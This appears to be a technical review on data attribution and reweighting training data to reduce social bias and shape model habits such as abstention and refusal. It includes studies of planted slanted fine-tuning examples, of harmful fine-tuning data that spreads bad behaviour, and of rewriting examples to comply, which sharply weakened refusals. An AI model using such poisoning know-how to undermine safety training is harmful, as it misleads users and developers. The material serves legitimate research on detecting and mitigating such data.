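The stand-in can be misleading because it measures the probability of particular sentences. A training example could make "I cannot provide a reliable answer" more likely without making the model decline more questions.

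For social bias, pairs of sentences offer a closer match. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two common benchmarks, compare sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. This share has no useful slope because it changes only when the more probable sentence in a pair switches. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses the average difference between the two log-probabilities, which has a slope and could serve as $f$.

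### Approximating the curvature

The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For GloVe, holding the context vectors fixed split it into one small block per word. A language model's Hessian doesn't split into such small blocks. A single layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its Hessian block alone would have 16 trillion entries.

Luo and colleagues use EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), the usual approximation for large models. A layer multiplies its input $a$ by a table of parameters $W$ to produce an output. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta a^{\top}$. EK-FAC starts by assuming that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, which gives

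$$H_W \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \operatorname{mean}(aa^{\top}), \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}(\delta\delta^{\top})$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by all of $S$. In the example, $A$ and $S$ have only 4 million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole block, $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$.

The independence assumption can give the wrong amount of curvature. EK-FAC therefore keeps the directions that $A$ and $S$ define but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the training gradients in that direction. It still ignores interactions between layers. Luo and colleagues also leave out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and track only the layers that process each position separately.

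Scoring still takes a lot of computing time. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some computational shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the smaller model's scores still worked for training the larger one.

### The stage at which a bias appears

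GloVe trains once on one corpus, while a language model trains in stages. It starts with *pretraining* on a huge collection of text, often continues with *mid-training* on a smaller, more selective mixture, and ends with post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. A document weight affects only the stage in which it is applied, so by the time fine-tuning examples are reweighted, the model has already learned most of its associations.

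Yahia and colleagues measured bias at more than 780 points in the training of several models. In OLMo 2 1B, the bias scores rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through all the later stages, with small shifts for some types of bias. From early on, the model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the stereotyped words co-occurred more often in its training text, which is the mechanism behind bias in GloVe. These results suggest that the documents responsible for a social bias are mostly in the pretraining corpus. They aren't necessarily the ones the model was trained on first, because a well-shuffled corpus contains the same associations throughout.

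### Whether the scores find the right text

An attribution score is useful only if the text it picks out is what taught the model the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by creating cases where they knew which sentences had taught it. They chose a property, such as the use of "anymore" and similar words that normally need a negation, and removed every training sentence in which their filter found it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, because the removed sentences had made the difference on those. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question came from the removed set.

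The next table gives the highest share that any of three influence methods reached. The models were trained on 5.6 billion tokens of general text, except in the last row, where the model was trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The last column compares the highest share with the result for BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words. Other models, trained on less general text, gave a considerably higher share for reflexive pronouns.

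| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | Compared with word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | 86% | Better |
| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | Better |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | Worse (word matching found 100%) |
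| Facts, general corpus | "Paris is in France" | 35% | Better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 26% | Better |

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Ranking sentences with only one name so highly may be partly correct, because a model can learn a fact from indirect evidence. Removing the sentences that linked the two names, along with other mentions of the rarer names, lowered accuracy on facts by only three or four percentage points.

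A gender association probably resembles a fact more than a rule of grammar. No short list of words identifies the sentences a model learns it from, and many sentences each contribute a little. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that should depend on specific examples, so their better results may overstate how well the same approach would work on social bias.

The figures in the table come from ranking sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on the wrong one. Without this subtraction, the method did much worse on reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation. A query set for social bias should therefore include both versions of each sentence, as CrowS-Pairs does. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, worked best on grammar, and the correction brought no clear improvement. Comparing gradients without any curvature worked worst.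 These results come from one training run per corpus size, which is a concern because influence scores can change from run to run.

### Scores that change between runs

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of these examples received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Someone who deletes the top-ranked examples after one run could therefore delete different ones after another.

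Averages can hide how much the effect of deleting an example varies between training runs. In one of their hypothetical cases, deleting one example raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but only deleting the first would reliably help someone who trains once.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell, from the results of training, whether an example had been in the data. Suppose a test for this raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ and misses a real difference with probability $\beta$. Their score is

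$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of misses gives a $\mu$ of about 2.5. If the example makes no detectable difference, $\mu$ is zero. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their method, f-INE, estimates it from gradients collected at many points during a single run.

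Researchers tested f-INE by adding 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B, and did the same for abortion. These made the model more negative about both. For Biden, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarities. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less, relative to their size, than LESS's did across three training runs.

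This is a real improvement, but deleting the top fifth of the data would still leave up to 40% of the planted examples. The experiment tested whether the scores could identify these examples, but it didn't test whether acting on the scores changed the model's opinions.

### Weights of 2 and 0 in fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of weighting and deletion. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. For each model they selected the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest influence scores for abstention, which they call "helpful", and the 1,600 with the lowest, which they call "harmful". These labels refer only to the predicted effect on abstention.

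One "helpful" example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. One "harmful" example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

The researchers gave each set a weight of 2 in one experiment and 0 in another, retrained from the same starting model, and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size. All runs used the examples in the same order. If the scores were right, a weight of 2 on the helpful set or 0 on the harmful set should have increased abstention, and the reverse changes should have reduced it.

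Neither weighting nor deletion produced these effects reliably. The changes were small, varied during training and sometimes went the wrong way. Trying other weights, or sets of 1.25% or 5% of the data, didn't reveal a consistent relationship between the weight and the effect.

Luo and colleagues went through the data only once, and deletion was as unreliable as a weight of 2. The result therefore doesn't come from large networks training long enough to fit every example, which can remove the effect of positive weights.

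They then kept the selected questions but replaced the responses. To rewrite towards abstention, they used a pool of 80 general statements that decline to answer, and for the other direction they used 20 that agree to help. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after rewriting towards abstention.

| Model | Original data | Random set rewritten | Helpful set rewritten | Harmful set rewritten |
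|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In every model, rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores were useful for choosing examples. Rewriting also made the models decline some answerable questions. After the harmful set was rewritten, the share of Qwen3.5-2B's refusals that were appropriate fell from 75% to 64%.

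A first-order estimate shows why rewriting can do more. Deletion removes an example's existing effect, while rewriting removes it and adds a new one. If $I_k$ is the influence score of the original example and $\tilde I_k$ the score after rewriting, the predicted changes are

$$\text{deletion: } -\frac{I_k}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{rewriting: } \frac{\tilde I_k - I_k}{n}$$

If an example scores −1 and its rewritten version would score 5, deleting the example changes $nf$ by 1, giving it a weight of 0.5 changes $nf$ by 0.5, and rewriting it changes $nf$ by 6. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the rewritten responses, the average rose for every group of examples and went from negative to positive for the harmful set. They caution that rewriting is too different from a small change in weight to test the influence formula.

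The rankings transferred fairly well between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their helpful examples and 49.5% of their harmful ones, and examples selected with the smaller model were generally better targets for rewriting than random examples in the other three models. Scoring the data with a small model could therefore save much of the computation.

The researchers repeated the comparison for refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B and 300 new queries. HarmBench measures how well a model resists harmful requests. BBQ consists of questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Higher scores are better on both.

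| Change to the selected examples | Predicted effect on refusal | HarmBench | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.368 |
| Helpful set, weight 2 | Increase | 0.816 | 0.370 |
| Harmful set, weight 2 | Decrease | 0.863 | 0.363 |
| Helpful set deleted | Decrease | 0.825 | 0.359 |
| Harmful set deleted | Increase | 0.825 | 0.369 |
| Helpful set rewritten to refuse | Increase | 0.859 | 0.365 |
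| Helpful set rewritten to comply | Decrease | 0.416 | 0.357 |

On HarmBench, only one of the four weighting and deletion experiments moved the score in the predicted direction. Deleting a random set lowered the score to 0.806, a larger change than any of the four experiments produced. Rewriting the helpful set to comply had by far the largest effect.

The only measure of social bias here is BBQ, which was a secondary measurement. The BBQ score stayed between 0.358 and 0.370 under weighting or deletion, including with the random sets. The researchers had selected the examples for their effect on refusal, so this result doesn't show that weighting fails to reduce social bias. A fair test would need influence scores for BBQ or a similar benchmark.

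Rewriting may also be harder to apply to stereotypes. A stock refusal can replace the answer to almost any question, but an obituary of a male astronomer has no obvious unbiased replacement. Luo and colleagues say their method suits behaviours with a clear desired response and its opposite.

### Deleting examples for broad habits

Luo and colleagues cite an experiment from July 2026 that reached a similar conclusion about deletion. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose several habits that were more common after fine-tuning than before, including presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, using bold type, leaning liberal and refusing requests. They ranked the training examples by their likely contribution to each habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

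For most habits, this was no better than deleting random examples, with refusal the main exception. The result held for several ranking methods, including EK-FAC and a *language-model judge*, another model that read each example and rated how much it might encourage the habit.

The same methods did better in a test where the researchers knew which examples were bad. Fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

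| Method of choosing deletions | Share of the bad examples deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's internal activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge found almost all the bad examples, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it. EK-FAC found many more than random selection did, but the model gave almost as many harmful answers as it did after random deletion. The activation-shift method deleted slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but the model gave half as many harmful answers, so which bad examples remained also mattered.

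The researchers offer two explanations for the failure on broad habits. Each habit might depend on faint signals spread across most of the data, so that no small set of examples is responsible. Alternatively, the model may have learned to behave like an assistant before fine-tuning, so that almost any fine-tuning data brings out all of these habits. Training only on coding problems did produce many of them. The model also used bold type just as often after the researchers removed all bold formatting from the training data.

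Other researchers objected that OLMo 3's mid-training data already included material much like the fine-tuning examples, so deletion during fine-tuning came too late to remove the source of the model's habits. The original researchers largely accepted this. When they started from a version of the model that had not been through mid-training, coding problems alone reproduced the habits less completely. They also agreed that their result doesn't apply to filtering a pretraining corpus.

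A quick attempt to replicate the result on bold type raised another objection. Removing the formatting from a better-chosen part of the data did reduce the use of bold type. In the replication, however, the original model used bold type in 69% of its answers, not the reported 29%, although the two sets of questions may have differed. If bold type was already that common, fine-tuning contributed less to it than the experimenters assumed.

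These objections weaken the general case against deletion, but they make deletion during fine-tuning look less promising as a way to reduce social bias. Yahia and colleagues found that models acquire most of their bias early in pretraining, before fine-tuning.

### Weights in pretraining

An older experiment compared weighting and deletion in pretraining itself. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers used the scores in several ways:

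- *Filtering* deleted the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same.
- *Reward-weighted regression* kept every sentence but multiplied its loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Here $R$ is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights vary.
- *Conditional training* put a marker before each sentence to label it good or bad. When using the finished model, the researchers started each text with the marker for good.

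With a $\beta$ of 0.5, for example, a sentence that is almost certainly harmless has a weight near 1, and one with a 90% chance of being toxic has a weight of 0.17. This applies document weighting to sentences, but the weight depends on a sentence's content rather than its estimated effect on the model.

Weighting reduced toxicity only slightly and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Filtering was a strong alternative, although it damaged general ability when used for two other tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy code. Conditional training gave the best balance, cutting the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 while keeping performance on standard tests close to normal. With conditional training, the model still learned from toxic sentences, but it also learned to tell them apart from the rest, which it doesn't learn through weighting or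 deletion.

Coalson and colleagues tested deletion by influence score. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic completions, deleted them and trained again. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

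They then changed both the scores and the intervention. As in Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison, they subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, which removes the effect of common words and punctuation. They also scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. Finally, they selected up to 2% of all tokens and trained the model to make them less likely:

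$$L = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j + \sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. In effect, the selected tokens have a weight of −1. The method reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten, and the researchers report that the models remained fluent.

A negative weight works in a language model's loss, though not for GloVe's counts. It also avoids the problem of weights losing their effect over long training, because a network can't both predict the selected tokens well and make them unlikely. However, the second sum has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as a probability approaches zero. Penalising too much text could therefore damage the model, which is a good reason to limit the selection to a small share of the tokens.

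These effects are much stronger than those Luo and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. Coalson and colleagues studied toxicity, scored single tokens and used negative weights. When they tested document deletion, the results were about as disappointing as those in fine-tuning.

Weighting has had some success in pretraining for purposes other than reducing bias. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) describes PRESENCE, a method that weights small batches of text by *self-influence*, or how strongly training on an example affects the model's prediction of that same example. Early in training, text with high self-influence counts for more, because the model has much to learn from it. Later it counts for less, because by then the text with high self-influence is mostly garbled.

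With the smaller of two multilingual models, PRESENCE raised the score on one question-answering test from 72.9 to 74.1. The larger model's score rose from 64.2 to 77.8, but it started below the smaller model, so much of that gain may reflect poor initial training. The scores PRESENCE uses to weight text were also high for text from an unfamiliar domain, so its later stage could reduce the weight of rare dialects, much as word lists and quality filters delete them.

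### The nearest tests on social bias

As of early December 2026, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have weighted a language model's training documents by their estimated effect on a social-bias benchmark and then retrained the model, though several come close.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested deletion in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. In one test, the training set mixed ordinary examples with a distinct group of gender-biased ones, and they ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched those of biased outputs. The ranking identified the biased examples much better than existing detectors did, and retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced the bias. The result is encouraging for someone who suspects that a batch of bad examples has entered the data, but it is weaker evidence about deletion in an ordinary corpus, where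 the bias comes from many unremarkable documents.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system for correcting stereotypes and unequal representation in fine-tuning text. The corrections clearly made the text less biased, but when the researchers fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on it, the effect on the models' bias varied considerably between benchmarks. A less biased dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased model, especially if the model retains associations from pretraining.

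*RobustDebias* (2026) fine-tunes BERT with distributionally robust optimisation, which changes the training objective to give more weight to the cases the model handles worst. The weighting is meant to reduce social bias, but it isn't based on an estimate of each document's effect.

Yahia and colleagues' comparison of 25 pretraining mixtures comes closest to testing deletion at the stage where bias develops. They trained a billion-parameter model on each mixture, and some mixtures left out a whole source. Leaving out Reddit text moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Leaving out a collection of instruction data lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for bias about physical appearance.

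Quality filters were no more predictable. Keeping only the 10% of documents ranked highest by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Some of these shifts may be noise. CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across ten separate 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their training seed. If the billion-parameter models vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 3.7-point rise is probably real, but the 1.9-point fall may be noise. The score for physical appearance is even less reliable, because it varied by 19 points across the ten seeds.

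Removing a whole source, such as Reddit, is also a crude test of deletion because it removes text that weakens a stereotype along with text that strengthens it. Influence scores could in principle separate the two kinds of text, but so far the evidence that this works for social bias comes from word embeddings and from training sets with a distinct group of biased examples.

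## Checking that the bias fell and nothing else was damaged

A forecast of lower bias needs to be tested on a newly trained model. The first question is whether the bias score fell by more than chance would explain. The next questions are what the score measures, how far the improvement extends beyond the words used to set the weights, and what the model now does worse.

### Retraining with comparison arms

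The check needs four sets of training runs, or *arms*, that differ only in their document weights. One arm uses the chosen weights, and each of the other three tests a different explanation for the result.

| Comparison arm | What it tests | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Whether the bias fell at all | The weighted models score about the same |
| The same weights on random documents | Whether the choice of documents mattered | The random weights lower the bias just as much |
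| The same documents deleted | Whether partial weights have any advantage | Deletion lowers the bias as much and does no more damage |

For the random arm, shuffling the actual weights among the documents keeps the effective sample size the same. Swapping weights only between documents of similar length that contain at least one test word makes the comparison fairer, because documents without test words barely affect the score. For the deletion arm, the number of deleted documents should be chosen to bring the bias to about the same level as reweighting does, before comparing the damage.

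The number of runs per arm depends on the size of the drop, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation between seeds, $\sigma$:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a *power* of 80%, the probability of detecting a real drop. McGovern reported a drop of 0.116, and Brunet and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.150 on the same kind of corpus. These figures give about 26 runs per arm, or 104 for all four arms. With ten runs per arm, a real drop of 0.116 would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

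Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of 0.058 between weighting and deletion would take about 105 runs per arm, so in practice a weak method may never be distinguishable from deletion.

Pairing the runs by seed multiplies the number of runs needed per arm by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number from 26 to 13, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to three. The standard deviation is uncertain with so few pairs, and allowing for that raises the numbers to about 15 and five.

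The paired runs have to share as much randomness as possible. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends a separate seed for each source of variation. In GloVe, a document weight above 0 keeps every word pair in the matrix, so both runs can start from the same vectors and process the pairs in the same order. Deletion removes some pairs, which changes the order and probably lowers the correlation between the runs. Training on several processor threads adds noise that no seed controls.

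A pilot can measure the correlation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten paired seeds, then calculating the final number of seeds from the spread of the differences and the smallest improvement worth having. That number should be fixed in advance, because adding seeds until a result becomes significant produces false alarms. The number of seeds can easily change whether a result is significant. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a difference between two learning algorithms was not significant with five seeds but was with ten (p = 0.0037).

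For language models, the estimate of the spread between seeds has to come from the same kind of model and metric as the comparison. Yahia and colleagues compared ten seeds that changed both the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the spread in scores reflects both. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.2 points, for example, detecting a 2-point drop takes about six runs per arm, and a 1-point drop about 23. A developer who can't train a large model that many times can run the comparison on small ones, though the result may not transfer.

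More test questions can't replace more training runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and compared its word error rates across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual confidence interval for one run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Enlarging a separate accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made its single-run confidence interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds.

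### Whether the metric measures bias

A significant drop in the WEAT effect size may still reflect a fault in the test. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) conclude from two proofs that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

The first proof concerns word frequency. In embeddings such as GloVe, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how often the words co-occur, and common words tend to have longer vectors. WEAT uses the cosine, which divides the dot product by both lengths. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 6 with both "he" and "she", and the vectors have lengths of 3 for "door", 5 for "he" and 4 for "she". The cosines are 6/15 = 0.40 for "he" and 6/12 = 0.50 for "she", so "door" appears to lean towards women even though the dot products are equal.

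The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem often goes unnoticed because the words in pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, which is less likely for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Reweighting changes the counts, so it could affect the score partly by changing vector lengths.

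The second proof shows that with one word in each set, the effect size is always at its maximum, in one direction or the other. "Door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". Both results count as highly significant. Standard tests have eight or more words per set, so they don't automatically reach the maximum, but their results still depend on which words are chosen. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that a WEAT score for anti-Black bias mostly reflected how rare Black names were in the text.

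A debiasing method can also remove the bias that a metric measures and leave other bias in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) studied two methods that had greatly reduced gender bias by their own definition, which was how far each word lies along a line from "she" to "he". One method edits word vectors after training, and the other changes GloVe's training loss. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether the debiased vectors still separated the words that had been most "male" from those that had been most "female", a task where guessing would be right half the time.

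| Test | Edited vectors, before → after | Changed loss, ordinary GloVe → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". One explanation, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that removing a direction defined by "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove bias relative to other pairs, such as "policeman" and "policewoman".

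Neither method reweights documents, so these results don't establish what reweighting would do. Unlike McGovern's edits to the test words, retraining on reweighted counts can move the other words too. But if only 100 of 29,344 documents get a lower weight, most of the text that puts "nurse" near "receptionist" keeps its full weight.

Two metrics can also disagree about the same vectors. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" in three kinds of embedding and found the directions along which those differences varied most. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first direction nearly eliminated *direct bias*, the average position of neutral words along a gender direction. The WEAT score fell more slowly, sometimes rose as they removed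 more directions, and didn't change much when they removed any single one. They conclude that the bias WEAT measures is spread over many dimensions.

This is some reason to change the training text, since retraining can alter every dimension at once. It also means that a drop in either the WEAT score or direct bias may be weak evidence of a drop in the other.

### Embedding scores and bias in applications

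Users care about how a system behaves, and embedding scores don't reliably predict that. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the relationship between scores and behaviour on two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, in which a system decides which person a pronoun refers to. A biased system makes more mistakes when a sentence goes against a stereotype. The second was hate speech detection, where they compared accuracy on tweets aimed at different groups.

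Researchers made word embeddings more or less biased by deleting some of the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences before training, up to 5% of the data, or by adjusting the vectors after training. They then trained a system on each embedding and compared the system's performance gaps with the embedding's WEAT score. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no relationship between the two that held in every setting. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText, an embedding method that also uses parts of words.

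For English hate speech, they compared the system's recall, the share of hateful tweets it caught, on tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. The WEAT score and the gap in recall tended to move together when they changed the finished vectors, but in opposite directions when they deleted sentences, so someone who judged the deletion by WEAT alone could have made the application worse.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the metrics being compared often measured different biases. WEAT's science/arts test concerns fields of study, while the coreference test, WinoBias, concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. They trained 45 embeddings and calculated WEAT with job words taken from WinoBias. The rank correlations with coreference bias were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between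 −0.22 and 0.11 when they used the standard WEAT word lists.

The reply is convincing for coreference, but matching the word lists to the application didn't help much with hate speech, where no correlation exceeded 0.33. Even in coreference, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence on test data for another metric, whose strong correlation with application bias fell to $r^2 = 0.025$ when the two were measured on different datasets. The word lists therefore need to fit the application, but that may not be enough.

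More recent work on language models is somewhat more encouraging. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), reducing gender bias inside a model often made its later decisions fairer. But a larger drop in the internal bias score didn't reliably bring a larger gain in fairness, and one method overcorrected, producing extreme anti-stereotypes.

### Why weights are especially exposed

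Weights based on a metric are more exposed to its faults than most interventions, because the procedure looks for whatever lowers the score. Write a document's differential bias as $\beta_k = a_k + q_k$. Here $a_k$ is its effect on the association that people care about, and $q_k$ is its effect on quirks of the metric, such as the position of a rare word like "hers". With weights of $1-\eta\beta_k$, the predicted drops are

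$$\text{score: } \eta\sum_k (a_k+q_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{association: } \eta\sum_k a_k(a_k+q_k)$$

Suppose the two parts are unrelated, so that $\sum_k a_k q_k = 0$, and that $\sum_k a_k^2$ and $\sum_k q_k^2$ are both 0.02. With a strength $\eta$ of 5, the score falls by 0.2, but the association falls by only 0.1. The quirks can't cancel out across documents, because reweighting changes each document's weight in whichever direction lowers the score.

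Retraining doesn't reveal the problem if you evaluate the new model with the same metric you used to set the weights. McGovern used the same word lists to set her weights and to measure their success. A looser form of this practice is common. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes many papers for introducing their own metric to show that their debiasing method works.

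### Held-out words, a second metric and a real task

The simplest safeguard is to leave some words out when calculating the weights. For science/arts, the held-out list could include "biology", "engineer" and "sculpture", and names could replace "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg used names in this way and found that, after both debiasing methods, male and female names still differed significantly in their associations with career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts.

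Before retraining, one can predict the drop in held-out bias as $\eta\sum_k \beta_k\beta'_k$, the shared term from the formula for two metrics, where $\beta'_k$ is document $k$'s differential bias on the held-out test. If the sum is near zero, the weights are unlikely to reduce bias beyond the original words. The held-out words should be about as common as the original ones and chosen before anyone sees the results. If the original score falls and the held-out score doesn't, the reweighting has mostly changed the model's bias on the original test words.

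The second metric should differ in its formula as well as its words. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), which multiplies a word's vector by a gender direction without dividing by the word's length:

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = w^{\top} b$$

Here $b$ is a vector of length 1 along the main direction of differences such as "man" minus "woman". In theory, replacing that pair with "king" and "queen" hardly changes the result. Measurements with RIPA showed that word2vec roughly doubled the gender association of stereotyped words compared with the training text, from an average of 0.25 to 0.45, but on average left the association of neutral words unchanged. Measuring the text alone could therefore miss much of the remaining bias. The clustering test is another good choice because it can detect bias that has moved away from the gender direction.

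The last test runs the model on a task that resembles the intended use, or preferably on two. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), a method that reduced racial bias in a Llama model's university admissions decisions failed on hiring decisions. The systems built for these tasks have their own random seeds, so the task score also needs repeated runs.

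A model's bias score can also fall because the model answers fewer questions. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on the BBQ questions about stereotypes, where prompts that warned models about bias made them choose evasive answers more often and reduced their accuracy. The share of unanswered questions should therefore appear next to the bias score.

### Looking for damage

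General accuracy is the easiest thing to measure, and some debiasing methods fail even this check. In a comparison in *RobustDebias*, the AutoDebias method reduced bias strongly but severely lowered the model's score for handling ordinary language.

Passing is weaker evidence, because an unchanged score can't show that nothing else changed. The standard analogy score didn't noticeably change even when deletions reversed the gender bias in Brunet and colleagues' embeddings. It also averages over thousands of unrelated questions. If 50 of 10,000 questions are about astronomy and the model goes from answering 40% of those to answering none, its overall score falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

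For embeddings, nearest neighbours give a more sensitive test. Kresin and colleagues measure the share of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours that survive a change:

$$\text{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(w)\cap N_{\text{after}}(w)|}{k}$$

Retraining with a new seed also changes some neighbours, so two unweighted runs with different seeds are needed as a baseline. If "telescope" keeps seven of its ten neighbours between those runs but only four between an unweighted and a weighted run, the weights have probably disturbed its embedding. Kresin and colleagues also measure how far each vector moves. That works for edited vectors, but separately trained embeddings can be rotated relative to each other, so one would have to align them first.

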